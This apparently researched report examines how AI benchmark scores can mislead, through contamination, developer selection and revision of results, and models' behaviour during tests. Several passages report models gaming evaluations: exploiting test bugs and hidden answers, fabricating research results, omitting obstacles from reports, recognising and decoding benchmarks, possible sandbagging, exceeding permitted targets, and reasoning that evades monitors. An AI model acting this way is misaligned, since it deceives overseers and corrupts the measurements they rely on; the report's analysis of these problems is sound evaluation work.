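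Contamination means that a model has been exposed to a test's tasks or answers, either in training or during the test. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Training a model on the style of task a test uses is neither of these, and it may simply be good product development, but it can still make a score misleading. Keeping the tasks private helps against only some of these problems:

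| How the score rises | What would show it | Do private tasks prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task or its answer was in the training data | Scores fall on new tasks of equal difficulty | Mostly, if the tasks stay private |
| The agent finds the answer during the test | Records of the pages and files it opened | Partly, since the test environment may contain the answer |
| Training aimed at this style of task | Gains shrink on work in a different format | No |
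| The agent exploits the scoring | Close review of its steps and its finished work | No |

### When the test is in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, so a published test can end up in the training data by accident. Publication can't have inflated GDPval's original scores, because OpenAI released the 220 public tasks only when it announced the results. The training data for later models could include both the tasks and the human deliverables.

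A model that had seen the professional's deliverable for a GDPval task would know which figures to calculate and which issues to raise, even though the task has no single right answer to memorise. Its work would resemble the human's, so it would probably tie often. Ties were much more common for GPT‑5.2 Thinking than for GPT‑5, but a model will also tie more often as its work approaches professional quality. OpenAI could look for copying by checking whether its models' deliverables repeat arbitrary details of the human ones.

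Remembering a few tasks wouldn't change the score much. A model that wins or ties 75% of comparisons on unfamiliar tasks would score 77.5% if it remembered 22 of the 220 tasks and won or tied every comparison on those. Memory alone could explain the rise from GPT‑5's 38.8% to GPT‑5.5's 84.9% only if GPT‑5.5 remembered about three-quarters of the tasks. That is a large share, but OpenAI published all 220 together, so a model that saw one could easily have seen the rest. OpenAI could compare a model's results on these tasks with its results on the 1,100 unpublished ones, but it doesn't appear to have released such a comparison.

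### Old and new cases on ExploitBench

OpenAI did make a comparison of this kind in cybersecurity. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the older vulnerabilities might have been in the models' training data, so it built another version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version from June–August 2026 |
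|---|---|---|
| GPT‑6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

These drops could mean that both models had memorized many of the old cases. Memorization would fully explain the drops only if Astra had memorized every old case it couldn't otherwise solve, and Sol had memorized about three-quarters of the old cases it couldn't otherwise solve.

The 20 new cases, all serious vulnerabilities in recent versions of Chrome, may also be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. If half were impossible, Astra would have solved 78% of the other half. The turn limit also held Sol back, so its 11.5% with fewer limits is the fairer figure. With so few cases, the margin of error on Astra's 39.0% could be as wide as 21 points, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 100%.

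The scores alone don't show whether the gap between the two versions comes from memory or difficulty. OpenAI could find out by running both versions on a model whose training ended before the old vulnerabilities became public. That model couldn't remember either set of vulnerabilities, so any gap would have to come from difficulty.

Whichever explanation is right, the perfect score is a poor guide to how Astra handles a recent vulnerability. Astra's lead over Sol is more convincing evidence of capability. Even if Sol's score is taken as 11.5%, Astra solved more than three times as many of the new cases, though Astra is the later model and its training data may have included some of the summer's cases. Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test, which it is very unlikely to have memorised.

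### Finding the answer during the test

An agent with web access can find answers that it never saw in training. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on Humanity's Last Exam, it warned that a model can sometimes find exact answers online, for example in blog posts with sample questions. OpenAI blocked websites where it had seen models cheat. It also had another model read everything the agent's tools returned and flag any page or file whose main purpose was to give the exact answer to the question. OpenAI counted every flagged attempt as wrong. The agent could still use manuals, papers and reputable articles, even if they contained the answer.

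Even with these safeguards, the score can be too high if the monitor misses a leaked answer. The safeguards can also make the score too low, because most of the flagged problems had exact solutions on several websites unrelated to the exam, and a researcher at work would be right to use such a page. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it flagged, so it is hard to tell how much the safeguards changed the score. It also doesn't mention similar checks for the internal benchmark of knowledge work in the same announcement.

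BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web. According to a summary of Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, the model's answers to 11 of 1,266 problems came from benchmark materials. Another summary, *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts*, attributes nine of these cases to ordinary leaks. In the other two, the model suspected it was being tested, identified the test and recovered the answers. Answers came from benchmark materials on 0.87% of problems when several agents worked together and 0.24% otherwise.

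The leaks added less than one point to the model's score, even if it would have failed all 11 problems without them. But Anthropic can count only the cases it detected, and agents that search longer have more chances to find an answer. An agent with web search could also find answers to GDPval's public tasks, because the professionals' deliverables are online.

### Training for this kind of task

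OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional work, and highlights the model's ability to follow a company's templates and produce well-organised slides, which customers want. But an agent that has practised turning thousands of complete briefs into polished files could become excellent at GDPval tasks without getting better at finding out what a client needs.

The essay *How to game the METR plot* describes how easily developers can get such practice, by generating artificial tasks or paying suppliers such as Scale AI, Mercor and Surge to produce more of the kind that a test uses. METR's chart of AI progress depended on only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's result significantly. The essay argues that progress on the chart may not extend to other work because developers care about the same skills for other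 reasons. It doesn't accuse them of training for the chart.

Some suppliers also help create the tests. Scale AI, for example, built the *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* in finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) worked with 14 specialised data partners on *GDPx*, a new benchmark for economically valuable fields. They credit much of the recent improvement in specialist benchmarks to startups that build practice environments for training AI. If the same company recruits similar experts to write both practice and test tasks, the tasks may look alike even if they share no questions and the test is kept private.

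How far such training carries over to other work is uncertain. Astra's results on the new ExploitBench cases suggest that gains can extend to unfamiliar problems of the same type. Epoch AI cautions that the faster progress since 2024 may be less general than it looks. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, is well suited to tasks whose answers a program can check, so performance on tasks that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

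METR's recent work on tasks that require judgment partly supports both sides. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. So these skills also seem to be improving, though from a lower starting point.

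Comparisons between released models can't show how much of this is due to training, because the models differ in many ways at once. A developer could train two copies of one model, including GDPval-style tasks in the training of only one, then test both on professional work in a different format. If the extra practice helped only with complete briefs and single files, most of the resulting gain on GDPval would be little evidence that the model could do the rest of the job.

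### When the agent exploits the scoring

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT‑5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task didn't allow. Sol sometimes obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

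| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can change an agent's score a lot. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Sol's horizon varied much more, partly because METR has few long tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more.

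METR considers none of the three figures robust. They depend heavily on which cheating attempts METR detects and how it counts them, and the prompt and the task's wording may affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the collection can reliably measure. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

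The 11.3 hours could understate Sol's capability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. But counting cheating as failure is the right rule for someone who needs the work done, because an agent that gets a faulty payroll program through its tests hasn't produced one that works.

Keeping tasks private offered little protection here. Gary Marcus noted in *The latest AI scaling graph* in 2025 that METR kept most of its tasks unpublished so that developers couldn't train on them. But Sol could exploit weaknesses in the test environment without having seen the tasks before.

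Human judges can accept a deliverable that only looks finished, though they can't be exploited in the same way as test software. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged cases of Sol "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". A GDPval judge could easily miss an invented figure in a long report. OpenAI also found that its GPT‑6.2 models were more likely than GPT‑6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

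OpenAI reports progress on a related problem. After its agents broke into the AI-hosting site Hugging Face, it built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is hard or impossible. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. That is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside the test, but it could have detected that it was being tested.

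### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI found more signs that GPT‑6.2 Astra recognised evaluations than it had for GPT‑6 Astra. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish evaluations from real use even when it didn't say so.

Recognising a test isn't cheating, and it affects the score only if the model then behaves differently. An agent might check a spreadsheet more carefully in a test than for a customer, and its score would then overstate its ordinary performance. It might also hold back on a test of dangerous skills. Mowshowitz suspects GPT‑6.2 Astra of this because some of its biology scores fell slightly. But outside evaluators got mixed results on biology, and one group found large improvements, so the evidence for deliberate underperformance is weak.

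Models can also misjudge what a test is for. Forkast describes an evaluation by Apollo, an outside tester, in which Sol tried to work out what behaviour the testers were measuring. In about 70% of the samples where it tried this, it was completely wrong, and its strategy was ineffective.

Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by having another AI review the model's written reasoning. Such a review helped METR conclude that GPT‑5 was unlikely to be holding back strategically, and it also found many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The method may work less well on newer models, since OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring.

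In tests of office work, a model has little obvious reason to underperform, so the more likely problem is that it works more carefully than usual. A company could check for this by mixing test tasks into an agent's normal workload, with the same sort of files and instructions as its other work, and comparing the results with those from a formal test. Keeping the test tasks private doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognise the format of a test it has never seen.

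### Scores that are too low

Safety filters can make a model look less capable than it is. Kan and colleagues found that filters lowered the overall *GDPx* scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT‑6 Astra, so they also published a ranking that excludes cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, the three fields where filters sometimes intervene.

OpenAI handled refusals differently in its comparisons with Anthropic's models. It left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three tests in biology and medicinal chemistry because they refused most of the questions. On ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, it substituted the scores of Claude Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. Counting the refusals as failures would have understated Fable's capabilities, but leaving them out means that a biologist whose requests Fable will refuse gets no warning.

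Filters probably affect GDPval much less, since few budgets or slide decks would trigger them. The gap between what a model can do and what customers can use is much larger in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench when OpenAI ran it without production safeguards, but the public version refuses to create working attacks.

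## What difference does it make that the developer runs and reports the test?

OpenAI chose to run ExploitBench without safeguards and to put Astra's perfect score in its launch table. A developer that tests its own model makes many such choices, including which tests to publish, which rivals to show and when to stop using a test. These choices can mislead readers even if every published number is correct.

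### Choosing among true results

Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on a new model that is on average no better than the old one. Its scores are higher on some tests and lower on others, and the changes have a standard deviation of 8 points. If the developer publishes only the ten best results, they show an average gain of about 6 points. Each of those results is real, so an outsider who repeated the ten tests would confirm them.

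Selection has a smaller effect when the differences are due only to chance. If the two models were equally good on every test and the measured differences had a standard deviation of 2 points, the ten best would show an average gain of about 1.5 points.

What a developer emphasizes can have a similar effect. In its 2025 announcement of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported that the agent surpassed human performance on DSBench, a test of data science. For SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing spreadsheets, OpenAI compared the agent's 45.5% with 20.0% for Microsoft's Copilot in Excel in the main text, and gave the human score, 71.3%, only in an appendix. Someone who read only the main text would not learn that the agent fell well short of people on that test.

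A developer can make its own set-up easier to judge by reporting the same model's score under both its set-up and the original. OpenAI had used different spreadsheet software from the test's creators, so in the same appendix it listed the older GPT‑4o's score under both set-ups, 18.4% in the creators' and 16.8% in OpenAI's. Because these scores are close, the software probably explains very little of the agent's lead over Copilot.

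### The professional tests in the Astra launch

When OpenAI launched GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it listed seven tests under "Professional". One measures how accurately a model transcribes the printed music of string quartets. The other six are closer to office work:

| Test | GPT‑5.6 Sol | GPT‑6 Astra | Gain in points | Best Claude score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 | 31.4% (Fable 5.1) |
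| BenchCAD | 83.3% | 95.9% | 12.6 | 84.3% (Fable 5.1) |
| Internal Data Science Tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | 10.4 | 34.7% (Fable 5) |
| Internal Design Tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 | 35.8% (Fable 5) |
| BrowseComp | 90.4% | 91.5% | 1.1 | 90.8% (Opus 5) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 | 65.7 (Fable 5.1) |

The apparent gain depends heavily on which rows the table includes. A table with only AutomationBench and BenchCAD would show an average gain of 18 points, while one with only BrowseComp and the design tasks would show less than 2. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both the large gains and the small ones, as well as an outside index on which Astra trails all three Claude models in the table, but readers still don't know which other tests it ran.

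OpenAI describes the Intelligence Index as a broad measure of agentic work, coding, scientific reasoning and general capabilities. Astra's gain of 0.3 points over Sol suggests that it improved mostly in skills that count for little in the index. Comparing index scores from different launches can also mislead. OpenAI gave Sol 58.9 points on version 4.1 of the index in July, but 60.9 on version 4.1.1 in September. Astra would appear to have gained 2.3 points if its score were compared with Sol's July score.

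The two internal tests are much harder to interpret. OpenAI doesn't say on its launch page how many tasks there were, who graded them or what the percentages mean. A score of 50.0% on design could mean that Astra won half its comparisons with a human designer, earned half the points on a rubric, or completed half the tasks. Only the first would suggest human-level work.

For both tests, OpenAI compared Astra with Claude Fable 5, although Fable 5.1 was already out. It did include both Fable models in an internal test of database migration, where Fable 5.1 scored 57.8% and Fable 5 scored 50.3%. A similar improvement on the data science tasks would give Fable 5.1 about 42%, slightly ahead of Astra. In design, a similar improvement probably wouldn't close Astra's 14-point lead. OpenAI may not have had time to run every test on Fable 5.1.

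The professional tests had also changed since July, when there were five. Of those, only the Intelligence Index stayed under that heading. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows, moved to computer use, while GDPval‑AA v2, Big Finance Bench and an internal test of management consulting no longer appeared in the tables. Sol had scored 43.2% on the consulting test, but readers couldn't tell from the launch whether Astra was a better consultant.

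### The missing GDPval score

GDPval itself is also missing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called this odd, because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. GDPval is the company's best-known test of such work, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was telling reporters that it was reasonable to feel the AGI era had begun.

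OpenAI gave no reason for the omission on the launch page and doesn't appear to have given one since. It had already left out the comparison with professionals in July, so the omission was less sudden than it looked in September.

Astra's GDPval score could be missing for several reasons. GPT‑5.5 had already reached 84.9%, and judges disagree often enough that even a much better model might not score far above that. OpenAI may have been preparing GDPval v2, or it may not have wanted to pay for another round of expert grading. Astra may also have scored no better than its predecessors. OpenAI hasn't published anything that shows which explanation is right, so the missing score isn't good evidence that Astra did badly.

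OpenAI did eventually test Astra on work of this kind, according to a later announcement. It measured GPT‑6.2 Astra's gain over GPT‑6 Astra on GDPval v2, so it must have a score for both, though IBTimes UK reported neither. OpenAI also still seems to use GDPval in its economic research. Newsroom America tagged a December 2026 item about OpenAI's business customers with "GDPval benchmark" and "GPT-6", and its summary mentions a link between benchmark gains and faster growth in usage but gives no GDPval score.

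OpenAI handled another test more openly. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it explained that the coding benchmark was increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Readers could examine that argument and disagree with it.

In September, OpenAI also left out SWE-bench Pro, on which it had reported 64.6% for Sol and 80% for Claude Fable 5 in July. OpenAI's audit had found that the test rejected some correct solutions, which is a good technical reason to drop it, but dropping it also removed a 15-point deficit from OpenAI's tables.

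If developers dropped a test whenever a new model did worse on it than the old one, the published scores on every test would rise until the developers stopped reporting them. When developers replace a test, they could avoid suspicion of this by publishing the new model's scores on both the old test and its replacement.

### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published the Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on launch day, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies to show that several scores had changed. OpenAI told Forlini that the withdrawal had nothing to do with the scores.

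| Result | First version | Republished version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| New ExploitBench cases, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

Sol's hallucination rate was about three times Astra's in the first version and almost five times in the republished version. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimates.

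Noise could explain the change from 4.2% to 2% if the test had 100 items, but not if it had 5,000. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, pointed out that OpenAI's technical report on Astra doesn't give the number of items. They also suggested that rerunning tests under different conditions until the scores improve is good for marketing.

Not all the changes fit that suspicion. Two Claude models gained between one and two points each on HealthBench Professional, a healthcare test, and the republished version doubled Sol's score on the new ExploitBench cases, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. OpenAI also changed back most of the figures that had briefly favoured Astra. Astra's ARC‑AGI‑3 score was 98.6% in an embargoed draft and later 99.9%. ARC Prize reported those same scores at "max" and "high" effort respectively, so OpenAI may simply have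 switched to the highest-scoring setting.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because the model version and the test's settings often change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does something similar for its safety reports, but Astra's launch page has no change log. In the log for Astra's safety report, OpenAI noted on 22 September that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

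An older dispute concerned which model a developer had tested. Forlini recalls that in 2025 Meta denied boosting Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version instead of the released one. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Customers using the public model couldn't have detected this from the scores alone.

### Whose version of the test?

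Developers also disagree about how to run a test. Anthropic had modified two of the tests in OpenAI's tables. For BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI used Claude scores that reflect three modifications described in Anthropic's report on Fable 5.1. But for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI rejected Anthropic's modified tasks and grading and used the official settings. OSWorld's creators had reproduced the Claude result.

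The BenchCAD comparison is the less certain of the two. OpenAI doesn't say in its footnote whether it made the same three changes when it tested Astra. Astra's lead of almost 12 points may be too small if the changes repaired broken tasks and Astra ran on the unrepaired version, or too large if OpenAI's own set-up was easier. Modifying a faulty test can be right, but then every model in the table has to run on the modified version.

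OpenAI also changed how it reported BenchCAD scores between launches. In July it reported two scores for Sol, 70.6% without a Python tool and 83.4% with one. In September it reported only 83.3% for Sol and didn't mention a tool, though the models presumably used one. If so, a reader who compared Astra's 95.9% with Sol's 70.6% from July would think the gain was twice as large as it was.

A developer's reported lead over a rival can change substantially even when the models being compared are the same, as happened on Agents' Last Exam. In July, OpenAI reported that Sol beat Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points, 53.6% to 40.5%. In OpenAI's September table, Sol still has 53.6%, but Fable 5 has 48.7%, which cuts the lead to 4.9 points. OpenAI doesn't explain the revision there.

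IBTimes UK reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points in the November comparison on the same test, but Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over from Fable. If Fable scored around 59%, perfect results on all nine would have raised its average by only about 3 points, so the exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole lead. Averaging both models over the same 113 tasks would have been fairer.

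Sometimes the developer also tests and grades its rivals' models. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI tested the Claude models, with its GPT‑5.4 as the grader. When Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI used the answer from Claude Opus 5, which is weaker on that test. OpenAI disclosed all this in a footnote, but in the table the result appears under Fable 5.1's name alone.

### Private tasks and exclusive access

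A developer can reasonably defend not publishing its test, because private tasks are less exposed to contamination, but the developer itself still has the tasks.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent scored 27.4% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI runs. In a footnote to the launch announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had exclusive access to 237 of the 290 private questions in those tiers, or 82%.

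OpenAI's access to the questions doesn't mean it trained on them. One way to check would be to compare the agent's score on those 237 questions with its score on the 53 held back. Because 53 is a small sample, the margin of error on the difference could be as wide as 13 points, and the comparison might miss a moderate advantage.

Epoch AI graded the agent's answers, which protects against biased marking, but OpenAI ran the agent. OpenAI gave it a browser, a terminal and 128,000 tokens (units of text) per answer. Epoch AI had run OpenAI's earlier models with a Python tool, no browser and 100,000 tokens. The improvement OpenAI reported therefore reflects both a better model and a better set-up.

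Access to GDPval's tasks is more unequal, since OpenAI has all 1,320 and everyone else has 220. In the launch announcement, OpenAI reported that it had trained an experimental version of GPT‑5 to try to improve its performance on GDPval, and that its performance did improve. The experiment shows that a developer can raise a model's score by training it to do better on the test, but not whether OpenAI trained its released models this way or whether the gains carried over to other work.

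A developer can have good reasons to train towards its own tests. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* describes a test for which about 100 ChatGPT users wrote tasks they wanted help with, such as planning meals for a parent with diabetes, and rubrics for judging the results. If OpenAI trains its models to do such tasks, its customers benefit, but the rise from GPT‑5.2's 49.3% to Astra's 80% would then partly measure how well OpenAI had trained towards its own test.

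### Incentives in both directions

High scores help a developer win customers and recruit engineers, and Forlini adds that OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027. On some tests, however, a high score can also burden the developer with extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires these at set levels of dangerous capability, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations OpenAI uses to assess those levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

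The safeguards can annoy paying customers. After Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI warned that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. A developer could avoid the need for such checks by testing a model's hacking skills less thoroughly, with a weak scaffold or few attempts, and honestly reporting the low score that results.

OpenAI's record doesn't suggest that it always understates dangerous capabilities. It classified Astra as Critical, and in 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while admitting that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Hacking scores also have commercial value, and OpenAI put Astra's 100% on ExploitBench in the opening paragraph of its announcement.

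The incentives are much less balanced for ordinary office work. None of the framework's three categories covers accountancy or slide design, so a high GDPval score triggers no safeguards. Developers face pressure to score low mainly where a test of work overlaps with a test of dangerous capabilities, as in software security or AI research.

GDPval's first results are the best evidence that OpenAI didn't just design a test to put its own models first. OpenAI published a ranking with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at the top, released 220 tasks for rivals and critics to use, and listed the test's limitations. In July 2026 it again reported an unfavourable comparison, with Claude Fable 5 slightly ahead on GDPval‑AA v2. A company interested only in promoting its own models would have had little reason to do any of this.

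This openness is stronger evidence that the test ranks models fairly than that it compares them fairly with people. Every AI developer benefits when customers believe that AI can match professionals, whichever model comes first. OpenAI could have treated Anthropic fairly and still chosen tasks that favour both companies' models over humans.

### Who else can check?

Only the developer can test a model before release, unless it gives someone else access. That justifies publishing self-reported results on launch day. A few days or weeks later, outsiders can usually test the same model, although they can't always use the same settings or turn off its safety filters.

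| Outside check | What it covers | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Broad index, plus tests based on professional work | Rankings of models |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 specialised fields | Scores and rankings of models |
| METR's assessment of GPT‑5.6 Sol | Software and research tasks | A judgment against a safety threshold |
| Epoch AI's grading of FrontierMath | Mathematics | Share of correct answers |

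On the day GPT‑6.2 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it 5 points above GPT‑6 Astra and behind only Claude Fable 5.2. This independently supports OpenAI's claim that the model had improved, though the index covers much more than office work.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT‑6.2 Astra first overall but found it weak at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to measure the work where the most advanced models are most valuable. GDPx can therefore test whether Astra is good at finance or chip design, but it can't confirm a claim about GDPval's 44 occupations.

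R&D World reports that METR concluded Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. These conclusions don't address whether Sol writes a better audit report than an accountant does. An evaluator can have good access to a model and judge its dangers soundly without finding that out.

None of these checks repeats GDPval's blind comparison with professionals. Outsiders could repeat it for the public tasks. According to the conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, the release includes the requests, the reference files and access to an automated grader, but an outside group would have to hire its own experts. No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the comparison for a model released in 2026.

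Outsiders can't run GDPval v2 without OpenAI's permission, because the tasks are internal. OpenAI could keep the tasks private and still let an independent group run the models, recruit the judges and publish the score along with the number of tasks. Part of this is practical, since Epoch AI graded OpenAI's answers to FrontierMath without making the questions public. An outside group could also commission a few dozen new tasks to the same specification and check whether the models do as well on them.

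## What do tests built from the developers' own work show?

Staff at an AI company repair failed training runs and design experiments, and they know which solutions worked. Tests based on this work use real, recent problems, most of which have never been on the internet. The problems and their solutions are therefore less likely to be in the model's training data, unless the company included its own files.

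Developers also use the results in safety decisions. If AI speeds up AI research, each new model arrives sooner and leaves less time to check that it is safe. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, writes that Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its internal AI development.

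Outsiders can't see the tasks, the starting code or the staff's work records unless the company lets them. METR has had some of this access, and it hasn't always agreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

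### Code that runs 52 times as fast

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an engineering test that the company gives, in the same form, to every new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast.

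According to Anthropic, a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. The comparison is loose because Anthropic doesn't say how many people tried the task, how long the model worked on it, or how much further a person would get with another day. Still, a gap this large is good evidence that the model is better than most engineers at this kind of optimisation.

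The 52-fold figure measures how fast the finished code runs, not how fast research proceeds. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and it cautions against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code that trains Anthropic's commercial models.

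### Why the whole company speeds up much less

In September 2026, five months after the 52-fold result, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5. The company found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

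A rule from computing called Amdahl's law explains how a model can be far better than people at one task and still have a modest effect on the whole. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share is 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | It takes no time at all |
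|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

If researchers spent 5% of their time making training code faster, a model that did this instantly would speed up their work by only about 5%. Faster code would let the same chips run more experiments, so the benefit could be larger where researchers are waiting for computing time. But to double the pace by saving labour alone, AI has to do half of the work instantly or speed up more than half of it.

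Anthropic has already run into this limit. As its staff began to produce more code with Claude, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. The training-code task needs no human review, because a program checks whether the code works and how fast it runs. The model can try hundreds of ideas and keep the best, while a researcher choosing next quarter's experiments has no immediate score to guide the choice.

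Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but Anthropic's staff don't. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, it limits even the amount of code engineers can produce, however fast coding becomes. For example, engineers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output if every line still required the same amount of other work.

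An eightfold rise is therefore possible only if engineers used to spend seven-eighths of their time coding, or if the new code needs much less other work per line. The second is at least partly true. Anthropic reports that staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done. This work has some value, but probably less per line than the code people were willing to write by hand.

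### METR's estimate of the overall pace

METR published a more direct estimate in November 2026, after working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

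This doesn't necessarily contradict the Opus 5.5 system card. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, AI alone has made research about 1.8 times as fast. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 mainly because METR also had data from newer, unreleased models.

METR's estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. So one of the main pieces of public evidence that AI is speeding up real research is a set of test scores. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look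 faster. When METR added models from other companies, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4 times.

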